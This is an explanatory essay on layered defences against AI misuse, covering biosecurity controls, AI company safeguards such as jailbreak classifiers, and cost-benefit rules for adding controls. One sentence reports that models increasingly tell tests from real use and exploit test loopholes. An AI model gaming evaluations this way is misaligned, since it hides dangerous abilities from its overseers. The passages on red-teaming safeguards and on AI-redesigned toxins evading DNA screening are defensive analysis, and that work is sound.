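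Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of dangerous answers. Her company adds a filter that misses 20%, and expects the two together to miss 2%. But the reviewer assumes that the filter has caught the serious cases, so she skims and misses 60% of the dangerous answers that reach her. Together they miss 12%, more than the reviewer missed alone.

False confidence can do similar damage even if every control works as well as before. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and one control lets 100 of them succeed. The company adds two more controls, assumes that all three fail independently, and expects only one person to succeed. If a fifth of each control's failures are shared by all three, about 20 people will succeed. That is still a large improvement, but the company believes the risk is almost gone and opens the model to ten times as many users. With 10,000 people now trying to misuse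 it, about 205 succeed, roughly twice the 100 who succeeded when there was one control and fewer users.

### Different layers instead of duplicates

Defenders of layering can accept most of these objections but reply that they apply mainly to controls that closely resemble or depend on one another. Yang's results support this reply, since the fixed rules and the AI judge failed together about as rarely as independent controls would. Perrow's objection is also weaker for controls that don't interact, such as a chatbot's filter and a vaccine stockpile, because a fault in one cannot damage the other.

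*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that might break the law. It proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations, with some written in ordinary language and others in program code. If an attacker finds wording that confuses a language model, the program code may still block the action. If one organisation cuts its safety staff, the others keep theirs.

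Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, also recommend varied controls, partly because nobody knows the right numbers to multiply. A full calculation would require a list of everything that could go wrong and the probability of each event, and attackers keep changing both. They suggest using several kinds of filters with overlapping coverage and designing a system to stop and hand over to a person when something unusual happens. They expect calculation to become more useful as the data improves.

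Controls that look different can fail together if they depend on the same thing. Ten social media platforms may use ten separate programs to block images of child sexual abuse. If all ten rely on the same list of known images, a newly generated image gets past all of them. A hospital may have intrusion alarms and backups from different suppliers, but an attacker who steals one administrator's password might be able to turn off the alarms and delete the backups.

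Using different organisations does not fully answer Sagan's objection either. A DNA manufacturer could become less careful because it believes AI companies are already stopping criminals. Outside inspections would help. So would sending each organisation harmless test cases that its own control should catch, without telling it which cases are tests.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Layers can also act one after another as a disaster grows. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three such layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone. Resilience has a broader meaning in AI policy, where it also covers resisting and absorbing harm.

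The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and a 5% chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.05%. *Defense in depth*, a short reference page on the same model, explains that the effect depends on the proportional change. Cutting the first probability from 20% to 10% therefore lowers the overall risk as much as cutting the last from 5% to 2.5%.

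Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that investing significantly in all three layers is usually best. If governments make the cheapest improvements to each layer first, one that has already spent heavily on prevention may find it easier to halve the chance that another layer fails than to halve the remaining chance that prevention fails.

However, the controls are equally valuable only for preventing the final outcome. In the example, halving the first probability also prevents half of the catastrophes that would have killed many people without causing extinction, while better resilience at the last stage prevents none of them. This gives anyone who also cares about smaller disasters an extra reason to favour prevention.

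The same multiplication works for less extreme harms, as long as each probability accounts for what has already gone wrong. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance each year of breaking into a hospital's network, and a 50% chance of then reaching the patient records. The hospital's backups fail in 20% of ordinary tests. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance each year of losing the records permanently. But criminals who have reached the records may also have the password for the backups. If the backups fail 60% of the time then, the true risk is 3%.

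Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that affect every stage risk factors, and give bad global governance as an example. A condition that makes each of the three probabilities 50% larger multiplies the overall risk by about 3.4, while a measure that cuts each of them by a fifth nearly halves it. A competent public health service might do this for pandemics, even if it would not be the strongest control at any single stage.

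### Which controls did experts want to combine?

By 2024, few people had tested combinations of AI controls, so Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They contacted 303 people and received 76 complete answers. Each expert rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, weapons and public health threats, and discrimination. The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

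Almost two-thirds of the experts' selections included audits by outsiders before a model's release. Eight measures appeared in more than 40% of selections and had majority support for all four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Outside audits of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
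| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that would halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% |

Only the filters act on an attack while it is happening. Most of the other measures help people discover that a control is weak, or make a company do something about it. In a chemical plant, an audit would not count as a layer of protection because it cannot stop a leak, but it can reveal that two supposed layers depend on the same valve.

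The survey cannot show whether controls inside AI systems work better than controls in society, because all 27 measures were ones AI developers could take. The results show how often experts chose each measure, but not which sets of ten they thought would have the fewest shared failures. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator, but these conditions are rarely all met. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, so people with practical experience of running these controls had little influence on the results.

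Testing before release has become harder since the survey. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. An outside auditor who repeats the developer's tests would probably miss it too.

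## What would layered defence against AI-assisted biological weapons consist of?

If a developer's tests miss an AI model's dangerous ability in biology, an attack that uses it can still fail at several later steps, and different organisations run the controls at each step.

| Step | Main controls | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Model knowledge | Filtering the training data, training the model to refuse | AI developers |
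| Access to the model | Filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, checks on users | AI developers and companies that host models |
| Materials | Screening of DNA orders and buyers, security at pathogen collections, border checks | DNA suppliers, laboratories, customs officers |
| Laboratory work | Review of risky research, checks on who uses a laboratory | Universities, research funders, commercial laboratories |
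| Release | Investigation of suspicious orders, tracing of attackers | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Outbreak | Disease monitoring, vaccines, protective equipment, hospital planning | Public health agencies, hospitals, manufacturers |

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, covers a similar chain and includes attribution, working out who was behind an attack, as a separate step. Attribution comes late in the chain, but the prospect of being identified can discourage people from attacking.

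Some of these layers are weak. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk laboratory research only in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the head of the National Institutes of Health described the policy's main principles as ruling out some research altogether, monitoring risk across all biomedical research, and holding scientists, institutions and funders accountable for reporting it.

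### What AI companies have combined

Anthropic ties its safeguards to what a model can do. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also applies them when it has not established that a model is far enough below that threshold. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not shown this. In a small trial before the model's release, people using it wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet.

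Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a deployment part that limits what users can get from the model and a security part that protects the weights from theft. The deployment part depends on the security part, because someone with a stolen copy could run it without any filters. For deployment, Anthropic backs up the model's refusals and real-time classifiers with slower, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards and may catch attacks the faster ones missed.

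Anthropic lets some users work with models whose answers these classifiers do not restrict, and it relies mostly on vetting those users.

The security part of ASL-3 has deliberate gaps. About a week before the standard took effect, Anthropic changed it to exclude attacks by all sophisticated insiders and by any employee whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. In a later review of its policy, Anthropic credited the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to build stronger safeguards. But it had expected that, for more capable models, a single company would probably need help from governments to prevent misuse by states.

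OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. Like Anthropic, it did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's safeguards included refusal training, its two-stage filter, action against accounts that broke the rules, and a separate access route for trusted biologists.

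These safeguards cover only models that OpenAI hosts. A month later, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as possible, and judged that even this version fell short of High. That was a reasonable test for a model OpenAI could never recall. However, the decision to publish then depended entirely on one measurement of ability, with no filter or account check to fall back on if the measurement was wrong.

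### How much do models help beginners?

Both companies define their thresholds partly by how much a model helps people with little training. Most studies of this have asked people to write plans or find information, and the few laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

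The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest could use the internet but not AI models. Participants in both groups worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the work of building a virus, using a harmless one. Assessors did not know which group each participant belonged to.

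Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) finished the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the results were compatible with AI models doing anything from greatly reducing the completion rate to more than doubling it.

The models seemed to help people get further. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and less likely to be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most precise design work, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

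Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a beginner 1.32 times as likely to finish the main sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar beginners tried, about 66 would finish with the internet alone and about 87 with a model, or 155 at the top of the range. To cancel the model's effect, later controls would have to stop about a quarter of the people who could otherwise finish, or 57% at the top of the range.

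The real burden on later controls could be lighter or heavier than this trial suggests. It could be lighter because participants received a fully equipped laboratory, which a criminal would have to find, and because finishing these tasks is far from making a weapon. It could be heavier because the models are now well over a year old. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus that AI has overtaken experts with PhDs on some tests of knowledge that could help with biological or chemical weapons. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), whose authors work for a biosecurity funder that helped pay for the trial, says it will probably be the last of its kind to find no clear effect.

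The models in the trial also ran without safety classifiers, so its results apply better to unguarded models than to the protected versions most people use.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. According to IFP, almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic relies on such DNA. IFP and its partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order includes the sequence, so it can reveal more about what the buyer intends than a pipette order, which reveals almost nothing.

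The supplier first compares that sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Staff review any order with a close match. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose makes sense, since a dangerous sequence may be a normal purchase for a vaccine laboratory but alarming if ordered to a private address.

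Software is good at detecting sequences of concern that are already known. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind test by NIST, the US standards agency, in which every tool caught more than 95% of them. Checking customers takes more work. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

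### How many suppliers screen?

Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI. The share of companies that don't screen could be higher, since many orders go to large suppliers, which have screened voluntarily for years. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

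Companies that claim to screen do not always do it well. A team writing for IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. The team wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated these targets in November.

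A simple calculation shows why screening is worth having even when only some suppliers do it, and what its value depends on. Suppose a criminal picks suppliers at random, and the suppliers that screen stop 90% of dangerous orders. Each time a supplier stops his order, there is a 50% chance that he gives up or the police catch him. Otherwise he tries again.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the criminal eventually gets the DNA |
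|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

If nobody reported blocked orders and he never gave up, he would eventually succeed in every row. If he knew which suppliers did not screen, he would succeed at once in all but the last. In IFP's more detailed model, low coverage also achieves very little, and the benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen.

IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because a habitual car thief will eventually take a car with a tracker, whereas an attacker might place only a few orders.

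It is also hard to keep secret which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do, because the lists help criminals find those that don't. Yet CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers under the new American rules. Researchers would struggle to follow the rules without one. Requiring every supplier to screen would mostly solve the problem.

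### What governments require

The White House issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, replacing a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for themselves. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

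NIST will write the standards, verify the screening services and try to defeat them in tests. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately, for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The duties take full effect in October 2027.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. Manufacturers may offer to replace machines already in use but do not have to, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall on these older machines. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part in time.

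Private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market. The heads of leading AI companies support this too. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a public letter in June that GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes as a call for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Stronger screening reduces the damage that an AI developer's own mistakes can do, and DNA suppliers do most of the work of screening.

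European rules are less advanced. Britain has guidance for suppliers and has named mandatory screening as a priority. The EU's Biotech Act would loosen many biotechnology rules but includes screening as a central security measure. New Zealand has also introduced a bill. When IFP surveyed these efforts in June 2026, no mandate had yet taken effect in any of the three places.

American rules may reach some foreign suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

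### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of a toxin that the software would miss. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent redesigned sequences to four DNA suppliers for an early test, and that almost all the sequences passed screening.

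In the full study, published in *Science* in October 2025, the team redesigned 72 legally controlled proteins and generated more than 70,000 DNA sequences on computers, but did not physically make any of them. The screening tools often caught the natural versions but missed many of the redesigned ones. For variants of one toxin, detection fell to zero in some cases, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

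The researchers first reported the problem privately, as security specialists do with software flaws. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of work with screening companies and DNA suppliers on a patch, which suppliers around the world received before the paper came out. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

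The remaining 3% is less alarming than it sounds, because a protein that looks right on a computer may not work in a test tube. In a laboratory experiment with harmless proteins, redesigned versions did not reliably keep their function. The zero needs the same caution, since nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would have been dangerous.

In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repaired tools could also identify redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two of the four tools did so reliably, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools get better. A replacement would have to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and no such tool is ready for daily use.

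NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early method of hiding a watermark in AI-designed proteins without disrupting how they work. A DNA supplier that found the watermark would know more about where the design came from. A missing watermark would prove little, though, because many design tools are open source and a user could choose one that doesn't add it.

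### Which layers fail together?

The table groups the layers by what happens when the attacker uses an open-weight model.

| Layer | Does it still work against an open-weight model? | What could weaken it along with other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Partly, until someone retrains the model | The attacker picks a model whose developer did not filter |
| Refusals, classifiers and account checks | Hardly at all | The attacker removes them, or runs a private copy |
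| DNA screening | Yes | Most tools search for resemblance to known dangers |
| Laboratory oversight | Yes | An attacker may work outside any supervised institution |
| Police investigation | Yes | Police depend partly on reports from suppliers and AI companies |
| Disease monitoring, vaccines and hospitals | Yes | A cut in health budgets affects all of them |

For an attacker with a capable open-weight model, the first real obstacle may be the DNA supplier.

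DNA screening is the clearest example of a layer that is independent of the AI company, since jailbreaking a model has no effect on it. Screening tools are much less independent of one another. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises current efforts for concentrating on sequences from known pathogens, which leaves out harmful designs from other sources. A second supplier's check adds little if its tool has the same limitation.

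In its new role, NIST will set common standards, which should bring careless suppliers up to the level of careful ones. But it will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for determining them, so a mistake in either could affect every approved supplier at once. Testing whether each service catches the sequences that others miss would be a sensible use of NIST's limited budget.

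Police investigation is only partly independent of screening by suppliers. A supplier that recognises a suspicious order can report it as well as refuse it, but if its software misses the order, the police may not hear about it. Reports from AI companies, border agents or laboratory colleagues would give investigators a source that does not depend on that software. A shared record of orders, or clearing house, would also help, because one supplier may see only part of what a customer is buying. Early work on a clearing house has begun.

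Some attackers would not need to order a whole genome. IFP considers collections of live pathogens a comparably important point of control, and also wants checks at laboratories that run experiments for paying customers. Gronvall warns that screening synthetic DNA leaves other routes open. Better screening software is the best single place to start, but spending everything on it would be a mistake because of these other routes.

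Progress in AI could weaken several layers at once. A better model might give a beginner more useful help in the laboratory, while a better protein design tool makes screening less reliable. In the beta-factor model, this progress is a shared cause of failure, and it acts on the two middle layers that matter most once the weights are public.

The layers that respond to an outbreak are the least exposed to it. A vaccine works against a virus regardless of how someone learned to make the virus, and hospitals need the same beds and masks in a natural epidemic, which is why Gronvall wants more money for both. AI may also speed up vaccine design, but getting vaccines to people is slower. Although the COVID-19 rollout was the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

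## When is another control worth its cost?

A country could keep adding defences against biological attack, from border checks to vaccine stockpiles, and each would probably reduce the risk a little. But at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. The usual economic rule is to add a control if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its full cost. That cost includes the money to build and run the control, the good uses it blocks, any delay to useful products and the intrusion on people's privacy.

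### How many controls are worth having?

Suppose a company's AI model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this fails against 10% of attacks, an expected loss of $10 million a year remains.

The company then considers a filter that also fails 10% of the time. If the two controls fail independently, the filter reduces the expected loss to $1 million, a saving of $9 million. If a fifth of each control's failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor model gives a joint failure rate of 2.64%, and the filter saves only about $7.4 million.

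The filter costs $4 million a year to run. At the refusal rate Anthropic measured, it would also wrongly refuse 50,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million. If each refusal wastes 20 cents' worth of a user's time, users lose about $3.7 million a year, which brings the full cost to about $7.7 million. The filter is therefore worth adding if the failures are independent, but not if a fifth of them are shared. If only the running cost were counted, it would seem worth adding in both cases.

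Privacy has no obvious price, but the company can calculate how much its loss would have to be worth to change the decision. If failures are independent, the filter's benefit exceeds its cost by about $1.35 million. If the service has 10 million customers, the filter stops being worthwhile when each customer's loss of privacy is worth more than about 14 cents a year.

The table shows how much each additional control saves per year if a fifth of failures are shared, first for the $10 billion attack and then for one that does a hundred times as much damage.

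| Control added | Saving if an attack costs $10 billion | Saving if an attack costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First | $90 million | $9 billion |
| Second | $7.4 million | $736 million |
| Third | $590,000 | $59 million |
| Fourth | $47,000 | $4.7 million |

If each control has a full cost of $7.7 million, the smaller risk justifies one control and the larger risk justifies three. If the controls failed fully independently, the smaller risk would justify two and the larger risk four. Each new control has less risk left to remove, so only a very large potential loss can justify many controls.

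### The British test of gross disproportion

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a stricter test. Employers have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law can therefore require a measure that costs more than it saves. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

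The phrase comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The case was a personal injury claim, decided long before the 1974 Act that HSE enforces, according to SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*.

HSE has no formula for deciding when a control's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under the rules of thumb it reports, costs can be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

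In the AI example with shared failures, the filter costs $7.7 million, only slightly more than the $7.4 million it saves, so ALARP would require it. A third control at the same cost would save $590,000. Even ten times that saving is less than its cost, so ALARP would not require the third control. HSE warns its staff against demanding more and more barriers on the "belt and braces" principle.

But HSE counts only the costs that the company bears. Without the $3.7 million that users lose, the third control costs $4 million. That is less than ten times what it saves, so a factor of ten would make it compulsory, even though its total cost to society is 13 times what it saves. Regulators who use the ALARP test for a product with millions of users should count the users' costs as well.

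When employers weigh a measure's benefits, HSE requires them to count every danger it reduces, not only the one it targets. This favours many controls in society, such as extra hospital beds, which are also useful in natural epidemics.

ALARP is harder to apply when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that even a negligible chance of extinction would make the risk look infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer can stop when the cost of further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk, so someone must still put a finite value on the loss before the test can work.

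### The Gordon–Loeb model

A company deciding how much to spend on computer security can usually adjust the amount gradually. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a model for this choice. If an attack would succeed with probability *v*, and *L* is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability of success to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company should choose the *z* that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

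(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

Suppose a company's expected loss is $10 million and every $1 million of spending halves the remaining risk. The first million saves $5 million, the next saves $2.5 million, and the third saves $1.25 million. A fourth would save only $625,000, so it is not worth spending. If the company can spend in smaller amounts, the best total is about $2.8 million, or 28% of the original expected loss.

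Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The halving example belongs to another family with the same limit. Write *E* for the expected loss, and suppose that spending *z* leaves a loss of *Ee*<sup>−*kz*</sup>, where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The company should stop when another dollar saves exactly one dollar:

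*kEe*<sup>−*kz*</sup> = 1, which gives *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*

As a share of the expected loss, the best amount to spend is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which peaks at 1/*e* when *kE* equals *e*. The share is small when security spending is very effective, because a little of it removes most of the risk, and zero when spending is very ineffective. For example, if each million removed 9% of a $10 million expected loss, the first million would save only $900,000, so the company should spend nothing.

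The 37% limit depends on the assumptions that the company cares only about average gains and losses, faces one threat in one period, and gets a smaller return from each further dollar. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justifies spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, about how smoothly the returns diminish, the best amount could approach 100%. In the examples near 100%, later dollars are almost as useful as earlier ones, so the company keeps spending until it has nearly eliminated the risk.

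Gordon and Loeb also assume that security spending does not change how likely an attack is, but real criminals choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and rewards, and finds that the spending levels from the original model are generally too low. It can make sense to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

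Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for public assets or catastrophic losses. A hospital could use it as a rough check on its security budget, but a government should not use 37% as a ceiling on spending against pandemics.

### Estimating risk with and without a safeguard

Before applying any of these rules to an AI safeguard, a developer needs to know how much risk the safeguard removes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate this. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical hosted AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

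The developer compares three situations: no assistant, an assistant that answers every request, and an assistant with safeguards. In each, the yearly risk is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts each year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying.

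Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing down people who try to misuse an AI assistant. The developer pays a red team to get dangerous requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It tests account bans separately and adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account. If work that takes one month with an unprotected assistant takes three months with a protected one, some people will give up before they finish.

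The table applies the method to 100 attempts a year, with invented figures and $1 billion of damage from each success.

| Time people will spend | Attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss | | $65 million | $860 million | $130 million |

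The safeguards prevent $730 million of expected losses. Even with them, the assistant adds $65 million to the risk that would exist without it, an increase that Clymer and colleagues call the uplift. The developer would release the assistant only if the estimated risk was below a limit set in advance.

Controls in society fit into the same formula. Better vaccines reduce *D*, the damage from a successful attack, and DNA screening reduces *p*, the chance of success. If vaccines halve the damage, the expected loss with the protected assistant falls from $130 million to $65 million, and the loss with no assistant falls from $65 million to $32.5 million. The vaccines save $65 million, but the uplift falls by only $32.5 million. A developer or regulator who looked only at uplift would miss half of the vaccines' value, because vaccines also protect people from attackers who do not use AI.

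Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. It suits harms that take weeks of work, but someone can make a fake sexual image with one request, so a delay of a few hours would protect very few victims.

The method also relies on the developer being able to respond. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that had promised to correct problems within one month would have had time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. It could not do either if it had already published the model's weights.

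Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft makers test their engines, but their argument for safety also covers design decisions made years earlier. An AI developer that begins its analysis at release may never ask whether filtering the training data would have been cheaper than filtering the model's answers.

### How much should society spend against extinction?

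In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to existential risk, which he models as a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output (GDP) of about $85,000 per person. Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

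Someone willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk should pay much less for a programme that may barely reduce it. Jones therefore had to make assumptions about how well the spending works.

| Assumption | Main estimate | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
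| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

With the main estimates, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP, or about $850 per American each year, was justified in 65% of the simulations, but in 33% the best amount was zero.

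It is best to spend nothing when the risk is low or the spending does little to reduce it. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of the 1% in the main estimate. As in the halving example for computer security, each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so if the first dollar is not worth spending, none of the rest are.

The 8.1% average depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose to represent uncertainty, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given budget would remove. He also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so his estimate excludes the cost of delaying useful systems. His model does not show how to divide the money between safer AI and stronger hospitals, but it does show that people who care nothing about future generations can still have good reason to spend heavily. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar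 conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use such probabilities at all, because forecasters have no good way to justify them. Car insurers use records of past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary enormously.

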